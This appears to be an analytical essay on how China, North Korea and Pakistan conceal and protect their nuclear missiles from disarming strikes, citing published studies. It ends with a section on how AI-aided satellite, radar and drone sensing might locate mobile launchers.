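In August 1978 Deng called for fighting a guerrilla war with modern weapons, and the missile force came to operate in much that way. Wu pieces together its routine from Chinese newspapers and military books. In peacetime the missiles stay in underground facilities. On strategic warning, crews drive them to concealed sites and camouflage them. If ordered to fire, the crews move the missiles to surveyed launch sites. Alternatively, the missiles stay underground during the attack, and crews bring them out afterwards to fire.

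The force also tries to avoid being photographed on the road. When a unit is warned that a foreign satellite is about to pass overhead, it stops and covers its launchers. A 2004 Chinese military textbook cited by Acton recommends moving at night, under cloud or in the gaps between satellite passes, and sending out a small force to draw attention from a larger one. Stopping for satellites works only if there are few of them and their orbits are known.

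China also camouflages its silos. The DF-5 depended on camouflage because it could not move and took a long time to fuel. Chinese news reports say that China's own reconnaissance aircraft and satellites have failed to detect camouflaged missiles. That is a weak test, because American satellites may detect what Chinese ones cannot.

In peacetime China stores most of its warheads at separate bases from its missiles. Troops practise joining the two quickly, often at the launch site. According to China's 2008 defence white paper, the missile force goes on alert only when China comes under nuclear threat. Both the separate storage and the low alert level put safety and political control ahead of the force's survival. A surprise attack could destroy the roads between the missiles and their warheads before troops had joined them.

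### The tunnels and the missing plutonium

In the summer of 1995, China finished the Great Wall Project, its name for a program that had spent more than ten years building underground facilities for its strategic missiles. The details are secret. Foreign news reports describe facilities linked by tunnels, and Chinese state television has shown passages with rails on the floor and enough room for heavy vehicles.

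The tunnels were meant to help missiles survive, but they also make the missiles harder to count. A satellite image of an entrance can't show whether two missiles or twenty are behind it. Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, argued that China had thousands of nuclear weapons, and press accounts often gave a figure of up to 3,000. Viktor Yesin, a Russian general, also put the number in the thousands.

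Wu calls these claims baseless because China had not made enough bomb material. On Wu's assumptions, 3,000 warheads would need 12 tonnes of plutonium, and China had an estimated 1.8 tonnes. Even if Chinese designers needed only half as much plutonium per warhead as Wu assumes, the stock would be enough for at most 900 warheads, with nothing left in reserve.

The size of the stock is an estimate, and China could have made some material that outsiders don't know about. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than six. The reactors and processing plants needed to make that much plutonium would be much harder to hide than finished warheads in a mountain. The capacity of the tunnels is poor evidence of how many weapons China put there.

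But an upper limit on the number of warheads doesn't help an attacker much. An attacker who accepts Wu's figure of 200 to 300 still has to find them, and can't tell from the total which tunnels are empty.

### Does no first use cover a conventional attack?

By the 2000s China also had to consider a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. The United States was developing conventional missiles accurate and fast enough to hit missile sites at long range. China's no-first-use pledge seems to forbid a nuclear reply to such an attack. If China kept the pledge, an attacker could destroy its deterrent piece by piece without using a nuclear weapon.

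In the mid-2000s, Chinese experts debated whether to keep the pledge. China kept it, but the debate left outsiders unsure whether it was unconditional. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) argue that China has deliberately let this doubt persist. They draw on Chinese military writing and on interviews with civilian and military experts in Beijing in 2014. Some of these experts said the government had decided how it would respond but would not disclose the decision. Others thought China might use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack had consequences like those of a nuclear one, such as spreading radiation or destroying China's ability to retaliate.

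The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a text by China's Academy of Military Science, recommends something close to this, advising that letting different people say different things can sometimes deter better than speaking with one voice. The silence lets China discourage conventional strikes without breaking its promise or building a larger arsenal. It differs from opacity about weapons because China is withholding a decision, which satellites cannot photograph.

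Cunningham and Fravel warn that this ambiguity could backfire. American officials who doubt the pledge may conclude that China would abandon it altogether in a crisis. They may then plan to destroy Chinese nuclear weapons early with conventional missiles, the attack the ambiguity was meant to prevent. Most of the Chinese experts did not share this worry. They assumed that neither side would care enough about Taiwan or an American ally to risk nuclear war. Cunningham and Fravel think the experts underestimate how much the United States would care.

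It is hard to judge how much the ambiguity deters. Cunningham and Fravel could not interview the Second Artillery's own planners, and their interviews cover what Chinese experts hoped Americans would think rather than what Americans thought. American analysts did notice when China's 2013 defence white paper left out the usual mention of no first use, and they debated whether the policy had changed.

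### One missile, two kinds of warhead

An attacker who finds a Chinese launcher may still not know what is on it. Acton counts four versions of the DF-21, a medium-range missile. Two carry nuclear warheads and two carry conventional ones, one for targets on land and the other for ships. Satellite images show differences between the older nuclear version and the two conventional ones. Little is public about the design of the newer nuclear version, which China deployed in about 2015 or 2016.

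The DF-26, which China began to field in 2016, is harder to classify because the same missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An observer has to find out which warhead the crew has fitted, and warheads are small and easy to conceal.

China has so far limited the confusion by keeping nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades at separate bases. Acton estimates how much they might mix after leaving their garrisons by using a limit from the START I treaty, which confined Soviet mobile missiles to areas of 125,000 square kilometres, the size of a circle with a radius of about 200 kilometres. If Chinese launchers roamed as far, the two kinds would overlap only where their bases were less than 400 kilometres apart. Acton found just one pair of brigades that might be close enough, both with DF-21s. But Chinese launchers travel much further than 200 kilometres for exercises,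 and the 2004 textbook describes moving conventional missiles between regions in wartime. If brigades trained to fire the DF-26 with both kinds of warhead, the separation would disappear entirely.

This uncertainty might make a rival hesitate to attack any of these missiles, but it could also lead an American commander to destroy a nuclear launcher by mistake. One expert whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed feared that the United States might repeatedly destroy nuclear missiles on purpose and claim each time that it had mistaken them for conventional ones.

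There is little sign that China created this ambiguity to deter. A missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead is flexible and saves money, and separate brigades would be a strange choice for a government trying to confuse its rivals. Acton worries that China may merge the brigades anyway to save money.

### Why did nobody attack?

In 1969 Moscow had a motive and the means to attack China, and it did not think China could retaliate. It still held back, so something other than uncertainty about nuclear retaliation must have restrained it. The best evidence of the reason is Ogarkov's fear of world war and endless guerrilla fighting, though this comes from one conversation in a defector's memoir. The American reaction may also have mattered, since a Soviet diplomat had asked about it.

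The nuclear taboo explains less of this episode. Grechko seems to have felt no revulsion at the idea of using nuclear weapons, and the objections that Shevchenko attributes to Ogarkov were practical. Other Soviet leaders may have felt the taboo strongly without leaving a record, but it would not have stopped Moscow from bombing Chinese nuclear plants with conventional explosives.

After 1971 too many things changed at once to isolate the effect of any one. China deployed the DF-3 while it was making peace with Washington, and the Soviet Union was improving its own relations with the United States. The State Department's 1974 document lists all three as possible reasons why China had slowed its nuclear programme, without ranking them. The danger of a Soviet attack had probably faded for other reasons as well. The American Pacific Command's history for 1973, published by the Nautilus Institute,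 describes China as still preparing for a Soviet first strike on its nuclear forces, but calls a Soviet attack a remote possibility.

The United States may have had little reason to attack. Analysts at the time, quoted by the National Security Archive, thought that China wanted the bomb for prestige and deterrence, and that it was unlikely to use it first because retaliation would destroy China as an industrial or military power. A government that believed this had less to gain from a preventive strike.

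Alignment with the United States cannot explain why China was safe in the 1990s. The Soviet Union had collapsed, so Washington no longer needed China against it, and the United States and China came closer to conflict over Taiwan. According to Fravel and Medeiros, China reportedly had only four DF-5 missiles early in the decade and about twenty by the late 1990s, all in fixed silos. The United States still did not attack, but nothing suggests that it wanted to, so its restraint doesn't show that China's missiles deterred it.

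Opacity therefore mattered less than Wu's argument suggests, though it probably did matter. Foreign officials noticed the doubt China created, and it affected what they told their leaders. A report by the American Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) from about 1988 still assumed that China could retaliate, and warned that new Soviet or American missile defences would undermine that ability. We don't know whether these assessments ever dissuaded a leader who wanted to strike China. Wu's threshold is thus the point at which analysts began to take Chinese retaliation seriously, and a leader with a strong reason to attack might have been harder to deter.

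Some Chinese experts had also come to want more. One expert whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed in 2014 said China's leaders at the time would be satisfied only if American leaders were certain that China could strike back. Another thought at least ten missiles would have to get through American defences. China then had about sixty missiles that could reach some part of the United States, and it began a much larger buildup around 2019.

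## How do North Korea and Pakistan keep their weapons from being found?

North Korea and Pakistan have to hide mobile missiles in far less space than China. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, which is smaller than one of the areas to which START I confined Soviet mobile missiles. Pakistan is about seven times as large, but roughly half of its suspected missile garrisons lie along the Indian border. Each country also worries about two opponents. North Korea faces South Korea and the United States, while Pakistan keeps its weapons to deter India but fears that the United States might try to seize them.

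### What North Korea has

Estimates of how many warheads North Korea has vary widely. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that the country had assembled about 60 by January 2026 and had enough bomb material for at least 90. The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024) estimated about 50 assembled warheads. Gulf Times' *Why North Korea’s nuclear arsenal is a growing worry* quotes Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who put the number at "a few dozen". Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* reports a South Korean defence researcher's estimate of 130 to 150.

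Most of this disagreement is about uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, puts North Korea's plutonium at about 40 kilograms, but its highly enriched uranium at 330 to 1,860 kilograms. At 25 kilograms per warhead, the amount Wu assumed for China, that uranium is enough for 13 to 74 warheads. The South Korean estimate includes at least 115 uranium warheads. To build that many, North Korea would need the full 1,860 kilograms and a design that used only about 16 kilograms per warhead. A uranium enrichment plant is easier to conceal than a plutonium reactor, and North Korea may have others besides the known one at Yongbyon.

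38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts at least 10 intercontinental missiles, which carry only nuclear warheads, and probably a similar number of intermediate-range ones. North Korea also has more than 200 launchers for shorter-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and an unknown number for cruise missiles. If the longer-range missiles take about 20 of the 60 warheads, about 40 are left for the shorter-range and cruise missiles.

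An attacker that can't tell which of the 200 launchers are nuclear has to attack them all. If it had enough weapons for only half of them and chose targets at random, about 20 nuclear missiles would escape attack, however accurate its weapons were.

### Tunnels, launchers and fuel

North Korea already had a large force of road-mobile missiles when it acquired nuclear weapons. It has also built thousands of hardened underground shelters, according to *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (Bowers and Hiim, 2021). The shelters protect leaders and other forces as well as missiles, so an attacker who finds one still doesn't know what is inside.

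38 North judges North Korea's launchers highly survivable once they are hidden in the field, an assessment based largely on past hunts for missiles in Iraq, Yemen and Iran. But it assumes that the launchers leave their garrisons before the war starts, so they depend on strategic warning, as China's do.

Most North Korean launchers are wheeled trucks, which need a road or firm ground. The Pukguksong-2, a medium-range missile that appeared in 2017, travels on a tracked vehicle that can cross rougher country. It also burns solid fuel, which is loaded at the factory. Crews usually have to fuel a liquid-fuelled missile shortly before launch, using extra vehicles that make the unit easier to spot.

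North Korea's first two types of intercontinental missile to enter service, the Hwasong-15 and Hwasong-17, use liquid fuel. The Hwasong-18 of 2023 and the Hwasong-19 of 2024 use solid fuel. The switch to solid fuel is far from complete. Kristensen and Korda still list about 50 launchers for Scud missiles and more than 100 for the Nodong, both liquid-fuelled, but give no launcher counts for the solid-fuelled types.

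An attacker may have very little time, judging by two figures in Bowers and Hiim. In 2013 South Korea's plan allowed 30 minutes between detecting launch preparations and destroying the launcher. In 2018 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, said North Korea could launch a ballistic missile in about 12 minutes.

North Korea has also tried alternatives to hiding truck-mounted launchers in tunnels. It fired short-range KN-23 missiles from trains in 2021 and 2022, probably from the bed of a reservoir in 2022, and from a silo in 2023. A train can shelter in a railway tunnel, though it can't leave tracks that an attacker has already mapped. An underwater launcher is hidden from cameras and radar but can't easily move. An attacker who had learned to find trucks would need different methods to find each of these. But 38 North treats these alternatives as experiments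 and expects road-mobile launchers to remain the core of the force.

### What North Korea chooses to show

North Korea is secretive about where its missiles are but eager to show what types it has. It displayed new ballistic missiles at parades in October 2020 and January 2021, and they dominated international headlines for weeks, according to *North Korea's "Checkerboard" Threat* (Work and Slavney, 2022). Between 2020 and 2022 it also paraded three submarine missiles that it has never flown. A parade can't prove that a missile works, so North Korea publicises flight tests as well. Test footage shows that a missile flies, and often what kind of vehicle launches it, without showing where that vehicle normally hides.

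North Korea's missile displays also show analysts what shape to look for in satellite images. The government evidently thinks the risk is worthwhile, since a rival has to believe in the missiles to be deterred by them. The displays may also hide weaknesses. Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that North Korea has a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles, but cautious American planners have to allow for one.

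North Korea also learns from its tests how well its neighbours can detect its missiles. *How Some U.S. Satellite Data Could Aid Japan and South Korea* (Panda, 2023) describes several launches that the two countries missed or miscounted. In February 2023 Japan at first reported at least three missiles and South Korea two, and North Korean state media confirmed two the next day. In April 2022 neither country reported in real time a test of two missiles that flew low for about 110 kilometres. Both governments announce launches quickly because their publics expect it, and North Korea learns from each mistake which flight paths their radars handle badly. These errors involve missiles already in flight, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone could find the launchers beforehand.

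### Why hiding is harder for North Korea than for China

North Korea lacks the depth that protects China's inland silo fields. Bowers and Hiim note that South Korean ballistic missiles can hit most of North Korea from the southern tip of the peninsula. South Korea's F-35A stealth fighters could probably circle over the North undetected, and its F-15Ks far outclass the North's ageing aircraft. Airborne radars and cameras can also observe the North from outside its airspace, though mountains block part of their view.

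Short distances also give a launcher less time to escape. A ballistic missile fired from 500 kilometres away arrives in about six minutes. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can travel 4 kilometres in that time, so it must be somewhere in a circle of about 50 square kilometres. During the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, the launcher could travel far enough to expand that circle to about 1,260 square kilometres.

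A conventional warhead would still have to land very close to the launcher, but an aircraft overhead could follow the vehicle and guide a bomb onto it. North Korea's mountains leave few roads that can carry a heavy launcher, which makes launchers easier to follow, but they also provide many places to hide them in tunnels.

### South Korea's plan to strike first

South Korea has no nuclear weapons. In 2012 it announced a plan, called Kill Chain, to detect preparations for a North Korean launch and destroy the missiles before they fly. It would use missile defences against any that survive. After North Korea's fifth nuclear test in 2016, South Korea added a plan to kill the North's leaders in retaliation for any attack.

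South Korea has spent heavily on its plans to strike the North's missiles. Bowers and Hiim put the planned budget at about 28 billion dollars for 2020 to 2024, compared with 7 billion in the plan for 2016 to 2020. They find that carrying out the strikes would be daunting if the United States had abandoned South Korea. About 43 of its 59 F-15Ks would be ready at any time, and these could fire 86 long-range Taurus cruise missiles in a first strike. According to a South Korean news report, the wider missile force was meant to destroy 70 percent of the North's long-range artillery and missiles within 24 hours. If that share applied to launchers, 60 out of 200 would survive the first day, and many of the others might have fired before they were hit.

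Finding the launchers had been South Korea's weakest point, because it relied on American surveillance. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, told Bowers and Hiim that Washington had insisted on controlling that surveillance, partly because it feared being dragged into a war. South Korea has since acquired four Global Hawk surveillance drones and, through Project 425, five reconnaissance satellites. The first satellite, launched in December 2023, carries optical and infrared cameras. The other four, launched by the end of 2025, carry synthetic aperture radar.

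Bowers and Hiim thought the project could give South Korea full real-time coverage of the peninsula. That seems too hopeful, since a satellite in low orbit passes over within minutes, so five can't watch continuously. If crews need only 12 minutes to fire, a half-hour gap would give them enough time. Drones and a planned fleet of much smaller radar satellites could shorten the gaps.

A plan for a disarming strike may deter North Korea even if the strike would probably fail. Bowers and Hiim argue that the country's leaders have to consider the small chance that it would succeed. The threat to kill those leaders in retaliation could also work when success is uncertain, and Bowers and Hiim liken this threat to nuclear strategies that rely on first-strike uncertainty.

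But they also think the plan is dangerous:

- North Korean leaders might mistake other military activity for the start of the strike and fire first. They could attack South Korea while holding back their longer-range missiles to deter the United States.
- A strike on hundreds of military targets would look like an attempt to overthrow the regime, whatever South Korea said about its aims.
- Leaders who expect to be killed have little reason to show restraint or surrender. They might also avoid talking to the other side for fear of revealing where they are.
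- To make sure that retaliation followed their deaths, they might turn to predelegation. A 2022 law already provides for an automatic nuclear response if an attack endangers the command system.

North Korea can also protect its arsenal by building more missiles, because extra missiles cost less than the sensors, aircraft and interceptors needed to stop them. Its weapons tests since 2016 have included salvos, mobile launches and missiles that fly on unusual paths, which fits this argument. But North Korea had to worry about American strikes long before South Korea's Kill Chain, so the tests don't show how much of this effort was a response to South Korea.

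### Pakistan keeps the pieces apart

*Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Pakistan has about 170 warheads and could have about 200 by the late 2020s. It assigns the current warheads to 126 land-based missile launchers and 36 aircraft, with about eight in reserve. All of Pakistan's ballistic missiles except the Ghauri use solid fuel.

Pakistan stores its warheads away from its launchers. Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of its missile complex, said in 2013 that Pakistan keeps each warhead in three or four parts at three or four places, and that crews assemble it only at the last moment. Separating the parts makes it harder for a thief or a rogue officer to obtain a working weapon, but it may also make the weapon easier to disable. If a warhead has parts at four sites, and each site has a 90 percent chance of surviving and delivering its part,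 the chance of assembling the warhead is 66 percent. Spare parts stored elsewhere would raise that chance, and an attacker would first have to find the sites.

Moving the parts to hide them can also expose them to theft. In 2011 the journalists Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder reported that Pakistan was transporting nuclear components, and sometimes complete weapons, in ordinary-looking vans in normal traffic to hide them from the United States as well as India. A plain van is harder for a satellite to spot than a guarded convoy, but easier for militants to rob. The report relied heavily on unnamed officials, and Pakistan rejected it.

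Pakistan's fear of the United States has some basis. Kristensen and colleagues cite reports that the Pentagon drew up plans to seize Pakistan's nuclear weapons if the country lost control of them. Protecting the weapons from such a raid differs from protecting them from Indian missiles, because soldiers would need to know exactly where every weapon is and fight their way past the guards at each site.

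The launchers are much less well hidden in peacetime. Kristensen and colleagues publish the coordinates of several suspected missile bases identified from commercial satellite images. They can count garages and recognise launchers by comparing them with pictures from parades and tests. The garrison at Pano Aqil, 85 kilometres from India, has space for about 50 launchers, though support vehicles probably use some of it. Several bases have underground facilities whose contents are unknown, and the images rarely show which bases have a nuclear role. If Pakistan's 126 launchers are spread across nine missile garrisons, a surprise attack could catch an average of 14 at each.

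The Nasr, a battlefield missile meant to stop an Indian invasion, is the hardest to keep out of reach. It has a range of 70 kilometres, and one garrison that appears to house it is about 60 kilometres from the border. Crews have to bring it close to Indian troops to hit them, and small drones and artillery could find and destroy it there. Commanders might also need authority to fire it delegated in advance so they can use it in time.

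### India's counterforce options

The Nasr also helps explain India's interest in a disarming strike. *India's Counterforce Temptations* (Clary and Narang 2019) begins with India's failure to deter attacks by militants it believes Pakistan supports. After the 2001 attack on India's parliament, its army developed plans for quick, limited invasions that it hoped would not provoke a nuclear reply. Pakistan responded with the Nasr. India's doctrine is to retaliate massively against any nuclear use, but few people believe an Indian leader would kill millions of Pakistani civilians because Pakistan had used a small nuclear weapon on Indian troops inside Pakistan. A smaller Indian reply would leave Pakistan able to retaliate with its long-range missiles.

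A counterforce strike on those missiles seems to offer India a solution. Clary and Narang estimate that Pakistan has perhaps several dozen strategic weapons on land. Since 2003 India has bought more accurate missiles, more surveillance systems and missile defences, which go beyond what it would need simply to retaliate. Serving and retired officials have also argued that a preemptive strike could be compatible with no first use if Pakistan was about to launch.

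This evidence shows more clearly that India is interested in a new strategy than that it has adopted one. South Asian Voices' *Resisting the Counterforce Temptation* argues that other countries, including China, are also making their missiles more accurate, so India's purchases don't prove that its strategy has changed.

The strike would also be unlikely to work. Clary and Narang call its prospects dubious even against Pakistan's current force. Clary told Ankit Panda in an interview, *Shifting Nuclear Sands in South Asia*, that India's ability to destroy the weapons is useless if it can't find them. Critics cited by War on the Rocks think India lacks the surveillance and the numbers for such a strike.

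Pakistan has about 48 launchers for its two medium-range missiles, the Shaheen-II and the Ghauri. If each launcher had the same independent chance of surviving an attack, that chance could be at most about 1 in 450 for India to be 90 percent confident of destroying them all. Even if India succeeded, Pakistan would still have its aircraft and the Shaheen-I, which can reach Delhi.

Pakistan still can't ignore the possibility. Clary and Narang expect it to build more weapons and deploy them in riskier ways, because if it misjudged India's intentions, it would find out too late. In a crisis, Pakistan might fire its missiles early to avoid losing them, and India might strike even earlier to prevent that.

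### What the fighting of May 2025 showed

In May 2025, after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired conventional missiles at Pakistani military bases for several days. According to Kristensen and Korda, the targets included air and missile bases thought to have nuclear missions.

Kristensen and colleagues used Pakistan's public repair contracts to identify bases that had been hit, including Masroor, home to Mirage aircraft that probably have a nuclear role. The contracts also covered a runway at Sargodha. A missile training garrison and an underground storage area lie in and around the nearby Kirana Hills, where local videos seemed to show at least one explosion. An Indian air marshal denied targeting the hills and said the air force did not know what was there. The explosion may have been an accident.

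These strikes hit runways and hangars at places India already knew about, so they don't show that it could find a launcher that had left its garrison. The damage to air bases probably threatened Pakistan's aircraft more than its bombs, which it is likely to store elsewhere. Any nuclear bombs for the Sargodha aircraft may be at an underground site about 10 kilometres away or at another underground site.

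Opacity may still have made the strikes more dangerous. If India really didn't know what was under the Kirana Hills, it could have hit nuclear weapons unintentionally, and Pakistan could have taken this for the start of a disarming strike. Both governments played down the incident. Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the authority that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that the meeting had taken place. Tasleem argues in *How the Bomb Failed to Deliver Security in Pakistan* that the conflict exposed the limits of nuclear deterrence and has shifted Pakistan's attention towards conventional forces.

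### Which country depends most on hiding?

The three countries differ greatly in size, number of warheads and distance from their rivals. The warhead figures are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

| | China | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area in square kilometres | 9.6 million | about 0.9 million | 0.12 million |
| Warheads | 620 | 170 | 60 |
| Main rivals | United States, across the Pacific but with bases nearby | India, next door | South Korea, next door, and the United States |

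Differences in wealth widen these gaps. Pakistan's economy is roughly a fiftieth the size of China's, and North Korea's is perhaps a tenth the size of Pakistan's. China can afford hundreds of silos, better submarines and early-warning satellites, which give it several ways to rely less on hiding. Pakistan has fewer, but its main rival, India, has about as many warheads as Pakistan and much weaker surveillance than the United States.

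North Korea depends most on not being found, especially for its ability to strike the United States. It has more than 200 launchers that threaten South Korea and Japan, but perhaps only about ten intercontinental missiles. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten missiles, it would have a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. Suppose each surviving missile carried one warhead, and the United States fired four interceptors at it, each with an independent 50 percent chance of hitting. The chance that no warhead landed would be about 97 percent. If all four interceptors hit or missed together, that chance would be about 78 percent.

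Even if every North Korean nuclear missile were destroyed, the North's massed artillery could still hit Seoul. That threat may discourage a first strike as much as the hidden missiles do, and it doesn't depend on hiding the artillery.

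## What can AI-fused sensing find, and what does it miss?

North Korea's intercontinental missiles can deter the United States only as long as American forces can't find them all. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warned that new sensors and big-data analysis might expose mobile missiles and submarines, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar prediction about AI. But finding a launcher takes several steps, and AI speeds up some much more than others.

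### From a detection to a strike

An attacker has to detect an object, identify it as a launcher, track it as it moves, pass its location to a weapon, and confirm that it is still there. Suppose a radar satellite detects something the size of a truck on a mountain road at night. The radar image can't show whether it is a missile launcher or a timber truck, so the attacker sends a drone. The drone's camera shows eight axles and a long canister, so the drone has to follow the vehicle until a weapon arrives. If the vehicle spends ten minutes under trees, the attacker may have to start again.

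Much of the search takes place before a war. Lieber and Press (2017) describe peacetime efforts to locate garrisons, learn the crews' routes and routines, and map their communications. An attacker who knows all this can search a few valleys instead of a whole country.

American nuclear missiles can't receive a target's new location, or any other new information, after launch, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. The United States has not given them receivers because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, recalls an expert who wished that America's enemies would let their nuclear weapons accept such updates: "we'd be in there in a minute."

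Even a perfect track therefore can't help an American nuclear missile once it is in flight. To use the track, the United States would need aircraft close to the launcher, a new kind of missile, or enough warheads to cover everywhere the launcher could go.

### What each kind of sensor adds

Optical satellites take detailed pictures and have become cheap. Fetter and Sankaran compare the French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s, which cost $200 million and had a resolution of 10 metres, with the SkySats of the American company Planet, which cost less than $5 million and have a resolution of half a metre. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a given place about six times a day. But optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and places on land have both only about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber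 bases, and found that all four were visible at once for 64 of the 8,760 hours.

Synthetic aperture radar can penetrate cloud and some covers that block a camera. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine at North Korea’s Sinpo* (2020) describes how commercial radar images revealed an experimental missile submarine under an awning that North Korea had built over a dock. The operators of a radar satellite have to choose between scanning a wide strip coarsely and holding the beam on one spot for a sharp image.

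Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the radar. This is difficult from space because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger shift than the vehicle's does. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has still detected cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour.

Covering a large country this way used to be very expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites for finding mobile launchers. The system would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast-moving targets only 40 to 67 percent of the time.

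Small radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, but each covers only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the large satellites in that study. Matching the coverage of one large satellite would take about 100 small ones and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The large satellite would have cost about $1 billion, so the saving per square kilometre is modest. The main advantage of having many small satellites is that they pass over a place more often and from more directions, and an enemy can't disable the system by shooting down a few of them.

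Satellites can also intercept radio signals and locate the transmitter by comparing what several receivers pick up. This works in any weather, but only if the launcher's crew transmits. Crews can send very short bursts or use land lines instead, but Lieber and Press point out that a crew that communicates less is easier for an attacker to cut off from its own commanders.

Ground sensors can monitor a road junction for months or years. They record sound, vibration or radiation, and according to Press they can sometimes identify a vehicle's cargo as well as the vehicle. A camera in orbit can't collect this information. But somebody has to enter the country to plant the sensors, and a government that finds one learns that a rival is interested in the road.

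### Which steps machine learning speeds up

Machine learning helps most with identification. Developers show a neural network many labelled pictures of launchers, lorries and cranes, and adjust it until its answers match the labels. The network can then sort new pictures far faster than people can. Software can also combine detections from several sensors into a single track and suggest where to point a camera next. It can even give existing sensors new abilities. Engineers enabled imaging radars to detect moving vehicles largely by changing how the data is processed.

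Better software can speed up the analysis of images, but it can't make a satellite return sooner or let a radar see behind a hill. If an analyst needs an hour to find a launcher in an image and a missile then needs 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 60 kilometres in that time. A program that finds the launcher in a second would cut that distance to about 20 kilometres, making the area the attacker has to cover nine times smaller. Even instant analysis couldn't reduce the distance further, because the missile would still take 30 minutes to arrive.

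Recognition programs also have to handle images unlike the ones they were trained on. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental program that the US Air Force trained on data from a sensor viewing a single missile at an oblique angle, then tested on several missiles viewed from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent, which would have misled a commander who trusted that figure during a search.

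The test became public in 2021, and image recognition has improved so much since then that the 25 percent figure is no guide to current programs. The underlying problem is harder to fix, because a country may keep its best camouflage for wartime, leaving its rivals no pictures of it to train their programs on. Press expects programs to improve as developers train them on more data about launchers. That is probably right for launchers that exercise in the open, but less convincing for hiding methods that crews have never used outdoors.

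### A hundred launchers among a million trucks

Even a very accurate program can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million ordinary trucks, and a program detects 99 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the trucks. It flags 99 launchers and 1,000 trucks, so only about one flagged vehicle in eleven is a launcher. An analyst who takes a minute to check each vehicle needs about 18 hours to finish the list, which gives the launchers time to move.

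The attacker can look at every vehicle twice. It then has to decide whether to require both looks to agree or to accept a detection from either one:

| Rule | Launchers found | False detections | Chance of finding all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 99 | 1,000 | 37% |
| Two looks, both must agree | 98 | 1 | 13% |
| Two looks, either is enough | 99.99 | 2,000 | 99% |

Requiring a detection in both looks removes nearly all the false detections but misses one more launcher. Accepting a detection in either look finds almost every launcher but doubles the number of false detections. A sensible attacker would accept either look for the wide search and then check the results with a better sensor, though each extra check could discard a real launcher.

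The table assumes that the errors in the two looks are independent. Suppose instead that half the false detections are cranes of one type, which resemble a launcher in every picture. The program will flag the same 500 cranes each time, so more looks won't help. A different kind of sensor might be able to tell them apart from launchers, and if it ruled out 99 percent of the cranes, about five would remain.

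Different sensors can fail for the same reason. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked identical to a common lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. A camera and an imaging radar would both have failed, because both record the outside of a vehicle. An intercepted message or an informant might have revealed it.

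The attacker can also reduce false detections by searching less ground. If it knows that the launchers use only roads that carry 10,000 of the million trucks, the same program makes about ten false detections instead of 1,000. Knowing where the garrisons and routes are may therefore help more than a better program. But if the attacker is wrong about the routes, it will miss every launcher that uses another road.

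### How much of North Korea can the United States watch?

Lieber and Press argue that computers have weakened both hardening and concealment. In the 1980s an attacker gained little by aiming more than two warheads at a hardened target, because if the first exploded too far away, its dust cloud could destroy the warheads behind it. Accurate warheads seldom miss in this way, so an attacker can now send three or more. In their model, two 1985 warheads per target left eight of 100 hardened mobile-missile shelters intact. Two modern submarine warheads per target would be expected to destroy all 100 if the attacker quickly replaced any missile that failed early in flight. On these figures, a shelter protects a launcher mainly if the shelter's location is secret.

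To test whether launchers could stay secret, Lieber and Press modelled an American-led hunt in North Korea. They assumed that the launchers stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and that some of them disperse during a conflict. They then mapped the country's roads and calculated how much of the network various sensors could observe:

- A radar satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres of the peninsula could observe 90 percent of the roads on average. With twenty American and allied military satellites, the passes could come as little as 24 minutes apart, provided that the governments shared their data.
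- Four Global Hawk drones circling 80 kilometres outside North Korea could continuously observe 54 percent of the roads. Mountains or distance would hide the rest.
- Four stealthy drones inside the country could reach and identify a suspicious vehicle on 84 percent of the roads within five minutes, if other sensors told them where to look. The two groups of drones together could cover 97 percent.

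The abilities of American military satellites are secret, so Lieber and Press used a civilian radar as a stand-in. It could detect moving truck-sized vehicles across a strip 150 kilometres wide. They call this assumption conservative, which seems fair, since a military satellite is unlikely to be worse.

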